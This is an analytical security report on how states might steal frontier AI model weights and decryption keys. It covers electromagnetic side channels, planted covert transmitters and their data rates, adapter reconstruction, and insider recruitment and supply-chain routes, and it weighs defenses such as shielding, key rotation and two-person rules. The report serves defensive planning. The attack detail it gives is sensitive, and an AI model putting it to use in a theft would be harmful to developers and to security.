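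An attacker needs many more traces when the target has no built-in transmitter. Rambus' *TEMPEST side-channel attacks recover AES-256 encryption keys* describes Ramsay and Lohuis' attack on a Pynq, a small development board, from 1 meter away. They needed about 2.4 million traces, which took five minutes to record on equipment that cost less than €200, not counting the antenna. They worked in an anechoic chamber, which keeps out external signals and absorbs reflections. A data hall is full of other machines' signals, and its metal racks reflect them.

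A processor running a full operating system is harder still to attack. *Reality Check on Side-Channels* (Bhasin, Boyapally and Jap, 2024) describes an attack on a Raspberry Pi 4, a credit-card-sized computer, with the processor's metal cover removed and a probe placed on top. Background tasks interrupted the encryption and shifted its timing, so the researchers used only the 8 to 18 percent of traces with similar timing. Correlation power analysis failed, but a neural network recovered the key. The Raspberry Pi is closer to a server than a Bluetooth chip is, because it has several cores and runs an operating system. But it ran AES as ordinary software, and the probe was practically touching the chip.

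Servers normally run AES on dedicated circuits. Intel and AMD provide the AES-NI instructions, which take the same number of cycles whatever the data. *Frequency Throttling Side-Channel Attack* (2022) explains that this improves resistance to side channels, but also describes an attack on AES-NI that exploits changes in the processor's clock speed. Power draw can still vary when timing is constant. On a phone chip with similar instructions, an attack using a probe close to the chip took between 5 million and 30 million traces.

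None of these experiments attacked a server in a working rack, so they don't show that an attacker could recover a key from one at a distance. But recovering a key is a much smaller problem than recovering a model, because the attacker needs only a few dozen bytes, can test whether they are correct, and doesn't have to work through a long chain of layers.

### Breaking the chain

The obvious defense against the network half of the attack is to keep keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses a key internally and never releases it to other machines. The module still has to compute with the key, so its emanations can reveal it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list electromagnetic probing among the ways to attack such devices, along with drilling, acid, freezing and disturbing the clock. These attacks generally require physical access to the device, which a locked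 and monitored room can prevent.

The module also usually leaves most of the decryption to other machines. It unlocks a working key and passes it to the hardware that loads the weights. In the design by Thiergart and colleagues, only the accelerator can decrypt the weights, so it needs a working key. Shielding the module would then protect the master key but leave the working key exposed in the GPU hall.

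Key rotation, the regular replacement of keys, can't protect a copy that the attacker already has, because the old key still opens it. But once the developer has re-encrypted its own copies and destroyed the old key, no machine uses that key, so the attacker can't record more traces of it. The developer therefore has to rotate keys before the attacker can collect enough traces. The Pynq attack took five minutes at 1 meter. If it worked the same way at greater distances, by Kuhn's averaging rule it would take about eight hours at 10 meters and 35 days at 100 meters. Monthly rotation would be useless against a receiver in the next room but might just defeat one across the street. The developer also has to replace the key that encrypts the weights themselves. Many systems encrypt that key with a second one and rotate only the second, which leaves the first in use.

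Splitting the secret helps as well. If each accelerator's share of the weights has its own key, one recovered key decrypts only that share. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also recommend threshold cryptography, which divides a key among several machines so that no machine ever has the whole key. An attacker would have to record emanations from several machines, which the developer can place in different rooms or buildings.

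Code that resists side channels is cheap once someone has written it. GnuPG's developers released a corrected version of its encryption library after the attack on ECDH, according to Softpedia's *Israeli researchers get data from an offline PC through wall*. Programmers can also mask the computation by mixing in fresh random numbers, so that the attacker can't predict the intermediate values. Masking makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out. Bhasin and colleagues point out that neural networks can learn to combine the parts of a signal that masking separates.

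Unlike a patch, shielding works against attacks that nobody has published, but its effect depends on its construction. In one test in the survey of mobile devices, recovering a key took 276 traces with the device's shielding plate in place and 170 without it. By the inverse-square rule for traces, the plate weakened the useful signal by only about 2 decibels. A plate over a chip with a probe beside it is very different from a sealed metal cabinet with an antenna outside, but the result shows that adding metal does not necessarily give much protection. A proper cabinet for key-management hardware is far smaller than a shield for a hall full of accelerators.

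### Adapters

Some stolen weights would be small enough to bring the argument from size into question. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a common way to adapt a model to a new task. The developer leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction, called an adapter. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, the adapted matrix is

W' = W + B × A

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, the rank, is small. The adapter therefore contains r × (d + k) numbers for this matrix, compared with d × k in the original.

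For example, a model with 100 standard layers and a width of 16,384 has about 322 billion weights, or 12 × 16,384² per layer. Suppose the developer adapts the four square matrices in each layer's attention mechanism and stores every number in two bytes.

| | Numbers | Size | Share of the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 322 billion | 644 GB | 100% |
| Adapter, rank 4 | 52 million | 105 MB | 0.016% |
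| Adapter, rank 16 | 210 million | 419 MB | 0.065% |
| Adapter, rank 64 | 839 million | 1.7 GB | 0.26% |

Actual models differ in layout, but the adapter is usually a small fraction of the model. At 1 kbit/s, the rank-16 adapter would take 39 days to move and the base model 163 years. The analysis for the adapter would cost roughly $100,000 at the price per weight of the simulated attack on ResNet-18 by Qaiss and colleagues. However, that attack failed, and an attacker would still have to work through the layers in order.

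An adapter is a list of corrections to the weights of a particular base model, so it is useless without that model. Horvath and colleagues have in mind a company that adapts an openly published model. A thief can download the base model for free, so only the adapter is secret.

Some companies merge the adapter's corrections into the base model before running it, so the adapter is no longer stored separately in memory. This offers limited protection, because the difference between the adapted matrix and the public one still has rank r, and r suitably chosen rows and r suitably chosen columns of that difference determine the rest. In practice, rounding the combined weights would make the reconstruction inexact.

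If a frontier developer keeps its base model secret, its adapters are worth little to an outsider without the base, but they matter to a thief who has already copied it. If the developer keeps improving the same base with adapters, each one is a small update to the stolen model. The thief could often train a similar adapter, though, so the adapters most worth stealing are those trained on data the thief can't get.

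### Know-how, screens and credentials

Research methods can be even smaller. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for new techniques and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Someone who steals a method can use it in every later model if they have the computing power, data and engineers to apply it.

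Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some insights fit into a few lines of code, a brief conversation or an observed screen. Emanations are most dangerous when they come from screens. Eavesdropping on screens is much more mature than reading weights, as Kuhn showed by recovering laptop text through three walls. The attacker doesn't need to know the inputs or practice on a second device. *Deep-TEMPEST* (2024) applied deep learning to the emanations of HDMI, the common video connection between a computer and its monitor. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also cite work on "screen gleaning", in which attackers use a phone's electromagnetic signal to read a screen they can't see.

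A spy can also read a screen by looking at it. In a 2016 experiment that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, testers visited 46 companies in eight countries and captured sensitive information by sight in 91 percent of their attempts. About half the attempts took less than 15 minutes. Directional microphones can pick up speech from 150 meters away. The experts in the RAND study ranked human sources, including employees who talk too freely, above every technical threat. A developer should cover the windows and control visitors before shielding an office. But where a company has already done so, an attacker could get around those precautions by picking up a screen's emanations if they pass through the wall.

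Credentials are the least valuable of these small secrets by themselves. An attacker who captured a newly created access token or a recovery code from a screen could log in, but would still have to get past the network's monitoring and limits on data transfer. Codes that expire within a minute and login devices that never display their key make a captured screen image less useful. For the most sensitive systems, a developer can require two people to approve each action, so that the attacker needs both people's credentials.

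### Rooms and devices that need protection

The case for emanation protection is strongest for key-management hardware, because leaked keys could decrypt every encrypted copy of the model and because the equipment is small. A developer can put it in a shielded cabinet, keep it away from outside walls, and control the rooms next to it. Given the Bluetooth experiments, a chip that handles important keys should also not contain a radio transmitter.

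Next are the workstations of people who administer keys or work on the most valuable research, and the meeting rooms where they show that research on a screen. These are often in ordinary office buildings, where another tenant may be just behind the wall, as in the ECDH experiment. The same problem arises when employees do this work at home. The developer can move the most sensitive work into a few protected rooms instead of shielding whole offices. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest shielding secure meeting rooms, important servers and training clusters.

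If the accelerators decrypt the weights themselves, the GPU hall needs protection for its keys as well as its weights. Giving each accelerator its own short-lived key reduces what an attacker can gain there, and probably costs much less than shielding the hall. Storage that holds only encrypted weights and never the key can't leak the key through emanations, so its defenders can concentrate on preventing anyone from copying the file.

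## Planted transmitters and the limits on their data rate

A planted transmitter deliberately sends data by varying a machine's radio noise, power draw, light or heat. It therefore avoids the obstacles to passive collection, which are unknown inputs, deep networks and the need for millions of traces. The attacker's problem is planting it, through a supplier, an insider or an intrusion. An attacker who has done that would normally take the data out over the network or on a drive, so a covert channel is useful mainly where the developer has blocked or monitored those routes. States have put malware into isolated networks before. *RAMBO* (Guri, 2024) counts more than 25 reported programs that targeted secured and isolated systems, including Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges.

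### Channels made from ordinary computer parts

Most academic experiments assume an air-gapped computer, one with no connection to outside networks, and malware that can use only the parts already in it. In *AIR-FI*, Guri (2020) made a computer's memory emit signals in the Wi-Fi band. A software-defined radio received 100 bit/s from about 2 meters away, or 8 meters with one of the four test machines, while an ordinary Wi-Fi adapter received 1 to 16 bit/s. RAMBO, which also uses memory, reached 1,000 bit/s at 3 meters with 2 to 4 percent of bits wrong, and 100 bit/s at 7 meters with no errors. At 5,000 bit/s and above, the error rate was mostly over 5 percent.

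Video cables can transmit data over longer distances. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TEMPEST-LoRa*, sent data from a cable to commercial receivers for LoRa, a long-range radio system for low-power sensors. In an office, the data rate was 21.6 kbit/s at 10 meters and 21.0 kbit/s at 40 meters. The monitor could be dark during transmission. Outdoors, with a slower setting, the receiver could decode messages from 87.5 meters away.

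The newest channels are slower. In *SPECTER*, Choi, Jung and Yoon (2026) signaled by controlling the power state of USB devices, which gave at most 0.25 bit/s to a charging phone and 1 bit/s to an observer watching a mouse. *Bit2Watt* (2026) is mainly about using GPUs to disturb the electricity grid, but in one of its tests a GPU's changing load carried 50 bits without error to a nearby antenna.

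The table adds several older channels. The BitJabber entry comes from a comparison by Sun and colleagues, and the PowerHammer, MOSQUITO, MAGNETO and BitWhisper entries come from one by Choi and colleagues. *xLED* (2017) used the indicator lights on network equipment. The last two columns are calculated from the highest reported rate using the transfer-time formula, assuming no errors or pauses.

| Channel | Medium | Reported rate | Distance or receiver | 1 terabyte | 256-bit key |
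|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitJabber | Radio from memory | 100–300 kbit/s | Under 3 m, software radio | 309 days | 0.001 s |
| Sun and colleagues | Radio from video cable | 21.6 kbit/s | 10 m, office, LoRa receiver | 12 years | 0.01 s |
| Guri, RAMBO | Radio from memory | 1,000 bit/s | 3 m, desktop PCs, software radio | 254 years | 0.3 s |
| PowerHammer | Mains current | 10 or 1,000 bit/s | Sensor on the power line | 254 years | 0.3 s |
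| *xLED* | Light | 10–1,000 bit/s per light | View of the equipment | 254 years | 0.3 s |
| MOSQUITO | Sound | 10–166 bit/s | Nearby speakers or headphones | 1,500 years | 1.5 s |
| Guri, AIR-FI | Radio from memory | 100 bit/s | 2 m (8 m once), desktop PCs | 2,500 years | 2.6 s |
| *Bit2Watt* | Radio from GPU load | 100 bit/s | Antenna close by, 50-bit test | 2,500 years | 2.6 s |
| MAGNETO | Magnetic field | Up to 5 bit/s | Phone magnetometer | 51,000 years | 51 s |
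| Choi and colleagues | USB power | 0.2–1 bit/s | Charging phone or visible device | 254,000 years | 4 minutes |
| BitWhisper | Heat | 1–8 bit/hour | Neighboring computer | 114 million years | 32 hours |

BitJabber is the only channel that could, in theory, move a terabyte within the year that an OC4 operation lasts. Its receiver would have to sit within 3 meters of the machine, which in a data center means beside the rack, so the attacker would need someone to hide a recorder there and collect it later. Every channel except heat can send a key within five minutes.

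### From a desktop to an accelerator server

Servers that run frontier models are worse transmitters than the desktops in most of these tests. When Guri ran heavy calculations during the AIR-FI tests, the signal-to-noise ratio fell to 4.8 decibels with six processor cores in use and 3.1 decibels with eight. A server running a large model creates similar interference all day. Servers also seldom have a monitor attached, so the video-cable channel is unavailable in most racks.

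If only the accelerator can decrypt the weights, as in the design by Thiergart and colleagues, malware on the host computer can't read them. An attacker would have to run code on the accelerator or alter its hardware.

Using many machines at once would raise the total rate. At 21.6 kbit/s each, 143 transmitters would send about 3.1 Mbit/s. But Sun and colleagues note that a receiver may be unable to separate the signals of several computers transmitting with the same settings. Their fastest signal takes up 500 kHz, so 143 of them on separate frequencies would fill about 72 MHz of spectrum, which a radio monitor would be very unlikely to miss.

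Power lines carry even less data. *Bit2Watt* measured how changes in GPU load travel upstream and found that the server's power supply absorbs most of the fast variation. Variation below about 300 Hz passes through slightly amplified, and the battery backup system amplifies some of it further. A channel a few hundred hertz wide is too narrow to carry millions of bits per second, though it can carry a key.

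### Purpose-built radios

An attacker who adds a real radio avoids most of these limits. In *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues (2025) studied a device with built-in Wi-Fi whose transmitter the manufacturer had secretly altered to leak the model. The transmitter hides one byte of the weights in every frame (packet) of ordinary traffic. They calculated a rate of 3,105 bytes per second, or about 25 kbit/s, from the timing of the frames. At that rate, their largest model, an image classifier of 21.9 megabytes, leaks in 1 hour and 58 minutes, and a terabyte would take about ten years.

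The rate is low because the transmitter hides the stolen data inside legitimate traffic. In the calculation, each frame carries 1,500 bytes of normal data and one stolen byte. A planted radio that filled the whole frame with weights would be 1,500 times as fast and could send a terabyte in about two and a half days. Ordinary Wi-Fi covers roughly 30 to 50 meters indoors and more than 100 meters outdoors, so the receiver could be in a neighboring building or a parked van.

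That arithmetic leaves out the hardest part, connecting the radio to the weights. The prototype had no AI accelerator, and the researchers supplied the weights from outside. Data center accelerators don't need Wi-Fi, so an attacker would also have to add a transmitter and an antenna. Because operators split a frontier model across several accelerators, the attacker would need an implant in each one or at a point that all the unencrypted weights pass through. IAPS warns of tampering with cables, cooling and power systems before installation. This equipment has room for a radio, but it never handles unencrypted weights if the links between accelerators are encrypted.

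Correcting reception errors adds to the transmission time. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, about 7 bits in 10,000 arrived wrong, and every model Barbaza and colleagues tested, except a small one with 8-bit weights, lost accuracy sharply. Sending the weights nine times and taking a majority vote on each bit solved the problem. Sending nine copies of a terabyte would take about three weeks instead of two and a half days, though a modern error-correcting code should need far less repetition.

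### Detecting a month-long transmission

To move one terabyte in 30 days, a transmitter has to sustain

R = 8 × 10^12 bits / 2.592 × 10^6 s ≈ 3.1 Mbit/s

A standard result in communication theory, Shannon's capacity formula, gives the weakest signal that could carry this:

C = B × log2(1 + SNR)

C is the highest possible rate in bits per second, B is the width of the radio channel in hertz, and SNR is the ratio of signal power to noise power, written as a plain number rather than in decibels. In a 20 MHz channel, a common width for Wi-Fi, 3.1 Mbit/s needs an SNR of 0.11, or −9.5 decibels. The signal could have about a ninth of the noise's power at the attacker's antenna, and someone glancing at a spectrum display there would not see it.

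The defender can monitor from closer than the attacker can. In open air, a monitoring antenna 5 meters from the rack receives a signal 26 decibels stronger than an antenna 100 meters away. If the attacker makes up 16 decibels with a directional antenna, the signal at the monitor is still about as strong as the noise, so the total power in that channel roughly doubles for a month. Walls between the rack and the attacker increase the defender's advantage. But a hall full of accelerators is noisier than a street, and its noise changes with the workload, so the defender needs a good record of what is normal.

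If the attacker transmitted for only an hour a day, when fewer people are around, the rate would have to be 24 times higher, about 74 Mbit/s, and the signal would have to be about a hundred times stronger in the same 20 MHz channel. Weights are therefore hard to send discreetly. Sending a key takes only a fraction of a second, so the transmission is much easier to hide.

Routine monitoring would probably miss both. *Bit2Watt* reports that the power meters in server racks take about one reading a second, too few to register fast changes in load. A simple classifier had limited success detecting the paper's attack on the power grid from routine data, but did much better with dedicated sensors on the power line and beside the voltage regulators. Nobody has shown that the same sensors would detect a transmitter sending data at low power.

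Guri expects radio monitoring to produce many false alarms, and Sun and colleagues point out that their signals resemble legitimate LoRa traffic. A data center that permits no radios inside can treat any such signal as suspicious, but it still has to rule out a sensor in the building next door. One sweep at installation is not enough, because an implant could stay silent during the inspection and start when told to. It would not need a radio to receive the command. In *Talking to the Airgap*, Staat, Davidovich and Paar (2025) showed that malicious code can turn embedded devices without radios into receivers for outside commands.

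### Smaller models and partial copies

A thief with a slow channel can also reduce the amount of data to be sent. The table uses the video-cable experiment's 21.6 kbit/s as an example of the rate of a fast channel made from ordinary parts.

| What leaves | Size | Rate needed for 30 days | Time at 21.6 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, 8-bit weights | 1 TB | 3.1 Mbit/s | 12 years |
| Same model, rounded to 4 bits | 500 GB | 1.5 Mbit/s | 6 years |
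| Smaller model | 100 GB | 309 kbit/s | 14 months |
| Small model | 10 GB | 31 kbit/s | 43 days |
| Rank-16 adapter | 419 MB | 1.3 kbit/s | 43 hours |

Rounding the weights only halves the transmission time, but it may also make the copy less sensitive to errors. In the Wi-Fi experiment, a small image network with 8-bit weights tolerated about ten times as many wrong bits as the 32-bit version. One flipped exponent bit can change a floating-point weight enormously, while the limited range of an 8-bit integer limits the size of the error.

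Taking half of the layers also halves the time, but the thief must then retrain the missing half before the model works, which takes a great deal of computing power at frontier scale. A smaller model is a better target. Developers often train one to imitate their largest model at lower cost, and if it takes up 10 gigabytes, a channel too slow for the large model can move it in weeks. The thief gets a weaker model this way, so size still protects the most capable model, but not everything else on the same servers.

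### The contribution of shielding

Banning portable devices is the simplest measure and stops the many published attacks that need a phone or another receiver within a few meters. The ban has to include watches, since *SmartAttack* (2025) uses a smartwatch as the receiver. It has no effect on a receiver across the street.

Hardware inspection looks for the transmitter itself, but a change inside a chip is hard to find. Barbaza and colleagues' alteration raised the share of the chip's logic in use only from 31 to 32 percent. Taking a chip apart layer by layer destroys it, and non-destructive methods need the design files or a chip known to be clean. The victim in the researchers' scenario has neither. A frontier developer that buys accelerators by the thousand can afford to destroy some samples and can press the manufacturer for help. But samples won't reveal an implant that the attacker put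 into only a few units.

Shielding works without anyone finding the implant or recognizing its signal. Suppose a planted radio uses a 20 MHz channel and reaches the attacker's receiver at 20 decibels above the noise, about what fast Wi-Fi requires. Shannon's formula then gives these upper limits:

| Shielding | Highest possible rate | 1 terabyte | 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 133 Mbit/s | 17 hours | under 0.001 s |
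| 30 dB | 2.8 Mbit/s | 34 days | under 0.001 s |
| 60 dB | 2.9 kbit/s | 88 years | 0.1 s |
| 100 dB | 0.3 bit/s | 880,000 years | 15 minutes |

With 60 decibels of shielding, stealing the weights would take 88 years, but an attacker who adds 16 decibels of antenna gain cuts that to about two. A stronger transmitter would shorten the time further but would be more likely to be discovered inside the hall. The shielding also has to enclose the whole room or cabinet, since the video cables that Sun and colleagues tested all had their own metal shielding and all still transmitted.

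A metal room does not block everything. *ODINI* (2018) and *MAGNETO* show that magnetic fields can carry data out of such enclosures. At the 5 bit/s reported in *MAGNETO*, an encryption key takes less than a minute to send. Power cables need filters where they pass through the wall, and the shield does not protect against a recorder hidden beside the rack. Shielding does make radio monitoring easier, because it keeps out signals from phones, broadcasts and neighbors' sensors that could cause false alarms.

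Shielding is a useful second barrier for weights if inspection misses an implant. It protects keys much less reliably, because an implant can transmit a key through 60 decibels of shielding in a tenth of a second. A developer worried about planted transmitters should first make sure that no single component can read a key that unlocks the whole model.

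## Network, insider and supply-chain theft compared with emanation collection

A state that wants to steal a frontier model would compare emanation collection with the methods it already uses. It may know of an unpublished flaw in the developer's software or an employee who needs money, or it may have influence over a company that supplies the data center. Any of these could give it the whole model, whereas published emanation experiments have recovered cryptographic keys from small devices and parts of small networks. The value of emanation protection therefore depends on how hard the other routes are and how much harder the developer can make them.

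### RAND's feasibility scores

RAND gave each of its 38 routes a score from 1 to 5 for every class of attacker. A score of 1 means a single operation has up to a 20 percent chance of success, and each further point raises the range by 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80 percent. The table compares side channels, which include emanations, with some of the other routes. A zero-day is a software flaw the vendor does not yet know about.

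| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Side channels, including emanations** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Software: flaw with an available patch | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Software: individual zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Credentials: social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Credentials: exposed passwords or keys | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence: bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
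| Human intelligence: placing a candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Supply chain: services and equipment | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Supply chain: outside code | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Physical: direct access to systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Physical: defeating hardware security | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Physical: armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Digital access to an isolated network | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

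Side channels rank low even for OC4 and OC5, the attackers who can use them. For each, 29 of the other 37 routes score higher. An OC5 attacker has a better than 80 percent chance of success with 20 of the routes, including all five forms of human intelligence that RAND lists. For OC5, only planting a backdoor in an access-control product and seizing the building with soldiers score lower than side channels.

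The scores are based on expert opinion. RAND interviewed 32 people, or 31 according to the report's conclusion. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, and the rest came from government, the security industry, independent AI research and the study of insider threats. They proposed scores, commented on RAND's drafts and then debated them in workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the routes. RAND calls each score a "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average. It disregarded claims that an attack was infeasible when a known attack contradicted them.

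That procedure works better for bribery than for emanations. Experts who disagree about whether criminals can bribe employees can settle the question with court cases, but few public cases show what an intelligence service can do with an antenna. RAND reports that experts' opinions varied especially widely on side channels, and that experts agreed less about OC4 and OC5 than about weaker attackers. The 2 and the 3 for side channels are therefore among the least certain numbers in the table.

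The scores also apply to an unusually easy target. RAND asked the experts to imagine an average technology company with only the basic security of SL1, plus a specific defense only where the attack consists of defeating that defense. Much better network security would make a developer harder to attack through software but no harder to attack by collecting emanations, so the ranking could be quite different at a facility that would consider shielding.

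RAND counts an attack as successful if it directly helps the attacker toward the weights, even if other steps have to follow, so a high score doesn't mean that the attacker gets the model. Recovering a decryption key from a machine's electromagnetic emanations would count, for example. The score of 3 for OC5 probably reflects keys and login secrets more than the weights themselves, which RAND notes many people consider too large to leak this way.

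Persistence improves an attacker's odds beyond what the table shows. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success, the middle of the range for OC4 side channels, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed 66 percent of the time. But attempts on the same building are not independent, because walls that stop the signal from reaching one antenna will probably stop it from reaching the next two.

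The scores date from mid-2024, before Horvath and colleagues published their recovery of a language model's weight from 1 meter away. That result might change an expert's estimate slightly, though it involved a single GPU and the attacker knew most of the answer in advance.

### What thieves have taken

RAND cites two leaks of model weights. Meta's language model appeared online in March 2023, and the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed a leak of one of its models in January 2024. RAND does not attribute either leak to a state. The espionage cases it documents mostly involve documents and credentials, so they show how well each route works but not that anyone has used one to steal a frontier model.

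In Operation Aurora, attackers used targeted phishing, fraudulent messages written for particular recipients, to steal documents containing trade secrets from Google and other leading American companies. In the attack on Microsoft's Outlook service known as Storm-0558, the intruders obtained a cryptographic key, used it to forge login tokens, and entered the accounts of dozens of organizations. An attacker who captured a key from electromagnetic emanations would hope for similar access.

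The large size of model weights offers little protection when someone misconfigures a system. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, many times the size of a terabyte-scale model, through an overly permissive access token. The data included passwords, keys and over 30,000 internal messages. RAND lists this as an accidental exposure and does not say that anyone stole the data.

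The closest commercial example of an insider on RAND's list is Hanjuan Jin, a Motorola software engineer whom prosecutors accused of sending confidential documents to China. An insider can remain active for years, as Ana Montes did when she spied for Cuba inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade. Her recruiters appealed to her opposition to American policy in Central America, and she passed on information rather than credentials or software.

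The supply-chain attack on SolarWinds, a maker of network software, had a much wider reach. Rodriguez and Harris (2024) discuss it in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview with the director of the RAND center that produced the study. A Russian espionage group corrupted the company's software updates, which about 18,000 organizations installed. The group then manually infiltrated more than 200 of them, including Microsoft, Cisco and the Pentagon. It copied emails, documents and certificates, which serve as credentials, and went undetected for about 14 months.

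AI developers have also faced a supply-chain attack, through PyTorch, a software library that much of the field uses to build models. Someone replaced a component of its test releases with a malicious package that extracted sensitive data from the machines that installed it. RAND does not report that the package took any weights.

Physical theft tends to be crude by comparison. Robbers broke into a Chicago data facility, incapacitated the guard and took thousands of dollars' worth of servers. It was the fourth break-in there in two years. In London, attackers posing as night janitors at a branch of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank installed keystroke recorders to capture credentials, which they hoped to use to steal hundreds of millions of pounds.

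RAND's list also includes a real espionage operation in which spies placed microphones in an office below the Egyptian embassy and picked up emanations from an Egyptian cipher machine. None of the side-channel attacks on the list involved stealing model weights.

The lack of a publicly known case is only weak evidence that no state has stolen weights through emanations. An intruder on a network leaves log entries that an investigator may find years later, while a receiver across the street leaves nothing on the victim's machines. Suppose, for illustration, that states had stolen weights this way five times, and that each theft had a 10 percent chance of becoming public. The chance that none would be public is 0.9^5, or 59 percent. Someone who had considered five thefts and no thefts equally likely should then lower the probability of five from 50 to 37 percent.

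Even thefts that a victim detects may stay secret. According to IAPS, OpenAI suffered a significant breach in 2023 and did not notify the authorities because it judged that the attacker had acted alone. National security experts told RAND that the public never learns of the vast majority of attacks by well-funded states. Attack techniques can stay secret too. IBM had discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of breaking ciphers, by 1974, and the US National Security Agency already knew of it, but academics did not publish it until the late 1980s.

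Secrecy could hide a theft of model weights through electromagnetic emanations, but it is not evidence that such a theft is possible, and the experiments on deep networks give little reason to think it is.

### Access, time and cost

A network intruder can start from another continent. The intruder may get in with a phishing message or a zero-day, then move from an ordinary employee's machine to one that can read the weights. RAND gives $500,000 as an example of what it might cost to buy or develop a zero-day for the Chrome browser, but states have cheaper sources. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that Chinese rules require researchers and companies with a presence in China to report the flaws they find to the government, which passes them to its own hackers. He also described the software and hardware used for machine learning as "shockingly insecure", partly because outsiders don't usually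 audit the built-in code of GPUs.

Once the intruder can read the weights, taking them is quick. A 10 Gbit/s connection moves a terabyte in 13 minutes. A cautious thief could spread the transfer over the 14 months that the SolarWinds attackers had, in which case

R = 8 × 10^12 bits / 3.7 × 10^7 s ≈ 217 kbit/s

Monitoring can catch a sudden transfer of a terabyte much more easily than a slow one, which can use less bandwidth than a typical video call. A thief with a fast, uncapped connection can therefore choose how quickly to send the data, which no emanation attack allows.

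An insider with permission to copy the weights may need no technical attack, and could write them to a fast portable drive in about half an hour. Recruiting that person takes time and carries some risk, but less than outsiders tend to imagine. RAND explains that a foreign intelligence service can pose as a transparency campaigner to an employee who thinks the company is too secretive, or as a safety advocate to one who thinks AI is advancing too fast. An employee who reports the approach would then name the wrong culprit.

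Some human sources can be reused more than others. A bribed engineer is useful at one company, but a service that trains job candidates can send them to several, because technology companies look for similar people. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated obtaining research methods through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. In RAND's table for weights, however, bribery becomes likely only at OC3.

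Supply-chain attacks usually take longer to prepare, but they can reach many targets. The Stuxnet operation reportedly used several front companies to get one mechanic into the Iranian facility, and attacked five vendors first. One altered update gave the SolarWinds attackers 18,000 possible victims, and a compromised accelerator supplier might serve every large AI company. A hardware implant can also last for years, but the attacker still has to get the data out.

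Emanation collection requires keeping a receiver near the right machines for long enough. The receiver can be cheap. RAND cites an experiment that used $3,000 of equipment to extract decryption keys from outside a room. A real operation would spend far more on renting a suitable room nearby, practicing on identical hardware, and paying the analysts. A collector outside the building runs little risk of discovery, but one who needs to put a probe on the chip must get past the same guards as a burglar.

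Large AI companies buy many of the same accelerators, so a state that learned to extract data from the emanations of one type of chip might be able to reuse most of that work at another data center. At each new site, it would still have to find a place for the antenna and measure the building's electromagnetic noise and the effect of its walls on the signal. A new chip generation or software version could also force it to repeat part of the work.

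An attacker can also use one route to make another easier. RAND reports that researchers extracted the embedding matrices of several OpenAI models by sending ordinary queries. If a model uses the same matrix to read its input, as some do, the extracted matrix could give an eavesdropper on a closed model part of what they lack, namely the inputs to the first layer. An intruder who can't copy the weights might still find the file layout, the machines' schedule or the GPU code, any of which would make an emanation attack easier.

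### Defenses and the attacker's next choice

Defending against one route of theft changes how attractive the others are, and reducing the number of people who can read the weights is the simplest example. Nevo asked Rodriguez and Harris to imagine a company that is 98 percent confident it can trust each of 50 employees. If each could leak the weights alone, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent.

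The same arithmetic can be used to estimate how much it could help to give fewer people access and to adopt a two-person rule. The last column below gives the chance that at least two of the employees are willing to leak, which is the minimum a thief needs if every copy requires two people.

| People with access | At least one willing | At least two willing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 26% |
| 20 | 33% | 6% |
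| 10 | 18% | 1.6% |

These figures assume that employees decide independently, but two disgruntled colleagues may influence each other, and a foreign intelligence service can recruit both. However, two willing people out of 50 have to find each other and hold the right permissions, so the risk under a two-person rule is probably well below the last column.

RAND suggests giving at most 50 people direct access on an isolated network and letting at most 20 copy the weights. Some experts insisted on reducing access to the low tens of people, while others considered that unnecessary or impossible. RAND also warns that a two-person rule is worthless if the software has an override or if someone can edit the files directly. A rule without such gaps makes a lone insider much less useful to an attacker, who will then look for flaws in the approval software or recruit someone who maintains the hardware.

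Employees who need to use a model rarely need to read its weights. A developer can give them an interface that accepts and returns text, or one that lets researchers train the model without copying it. The interface needs careful design, because even a function that returns a single weight could let a thief copy the model by calling it a trillion times. A good interface makes theft harder for both insiders and intruders who have stolen an insider's password.

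Confidential computing goes further by keeping data encrypted until it reaches a protected processor, as in the accelerator design by Thiergart and colleagues. RAND found overwhelming agreement that this was the next strategic step, though in mid-2024 the technology was not ready for production. Even with confidential computing, an attacker can still target the accelerator itself, the keys, and the physical signals from both. It increases the relative appeal of side channels more than any of the other defenses do, because it closes easier routes but leaves side channels open.

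Careful hardware sourcing protects against implants, including planted transmitters that could otherwise get data out of an isolated network. RAND asks developers to buy from reputable suppliers at its middle security level, and at its highest level restricts them to hardware made in-house or by an extremely reliable source. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo wants the US government to track components from factory to data center, including the shipping routes where someone could tamper with them. IAPS recommends moving production of key components out of China. These measures force a state that wants to plant an implant to corrupt a trusted supplier or intercept a delivery, but doing so wouldn't help it collect emanations from clean hardware.

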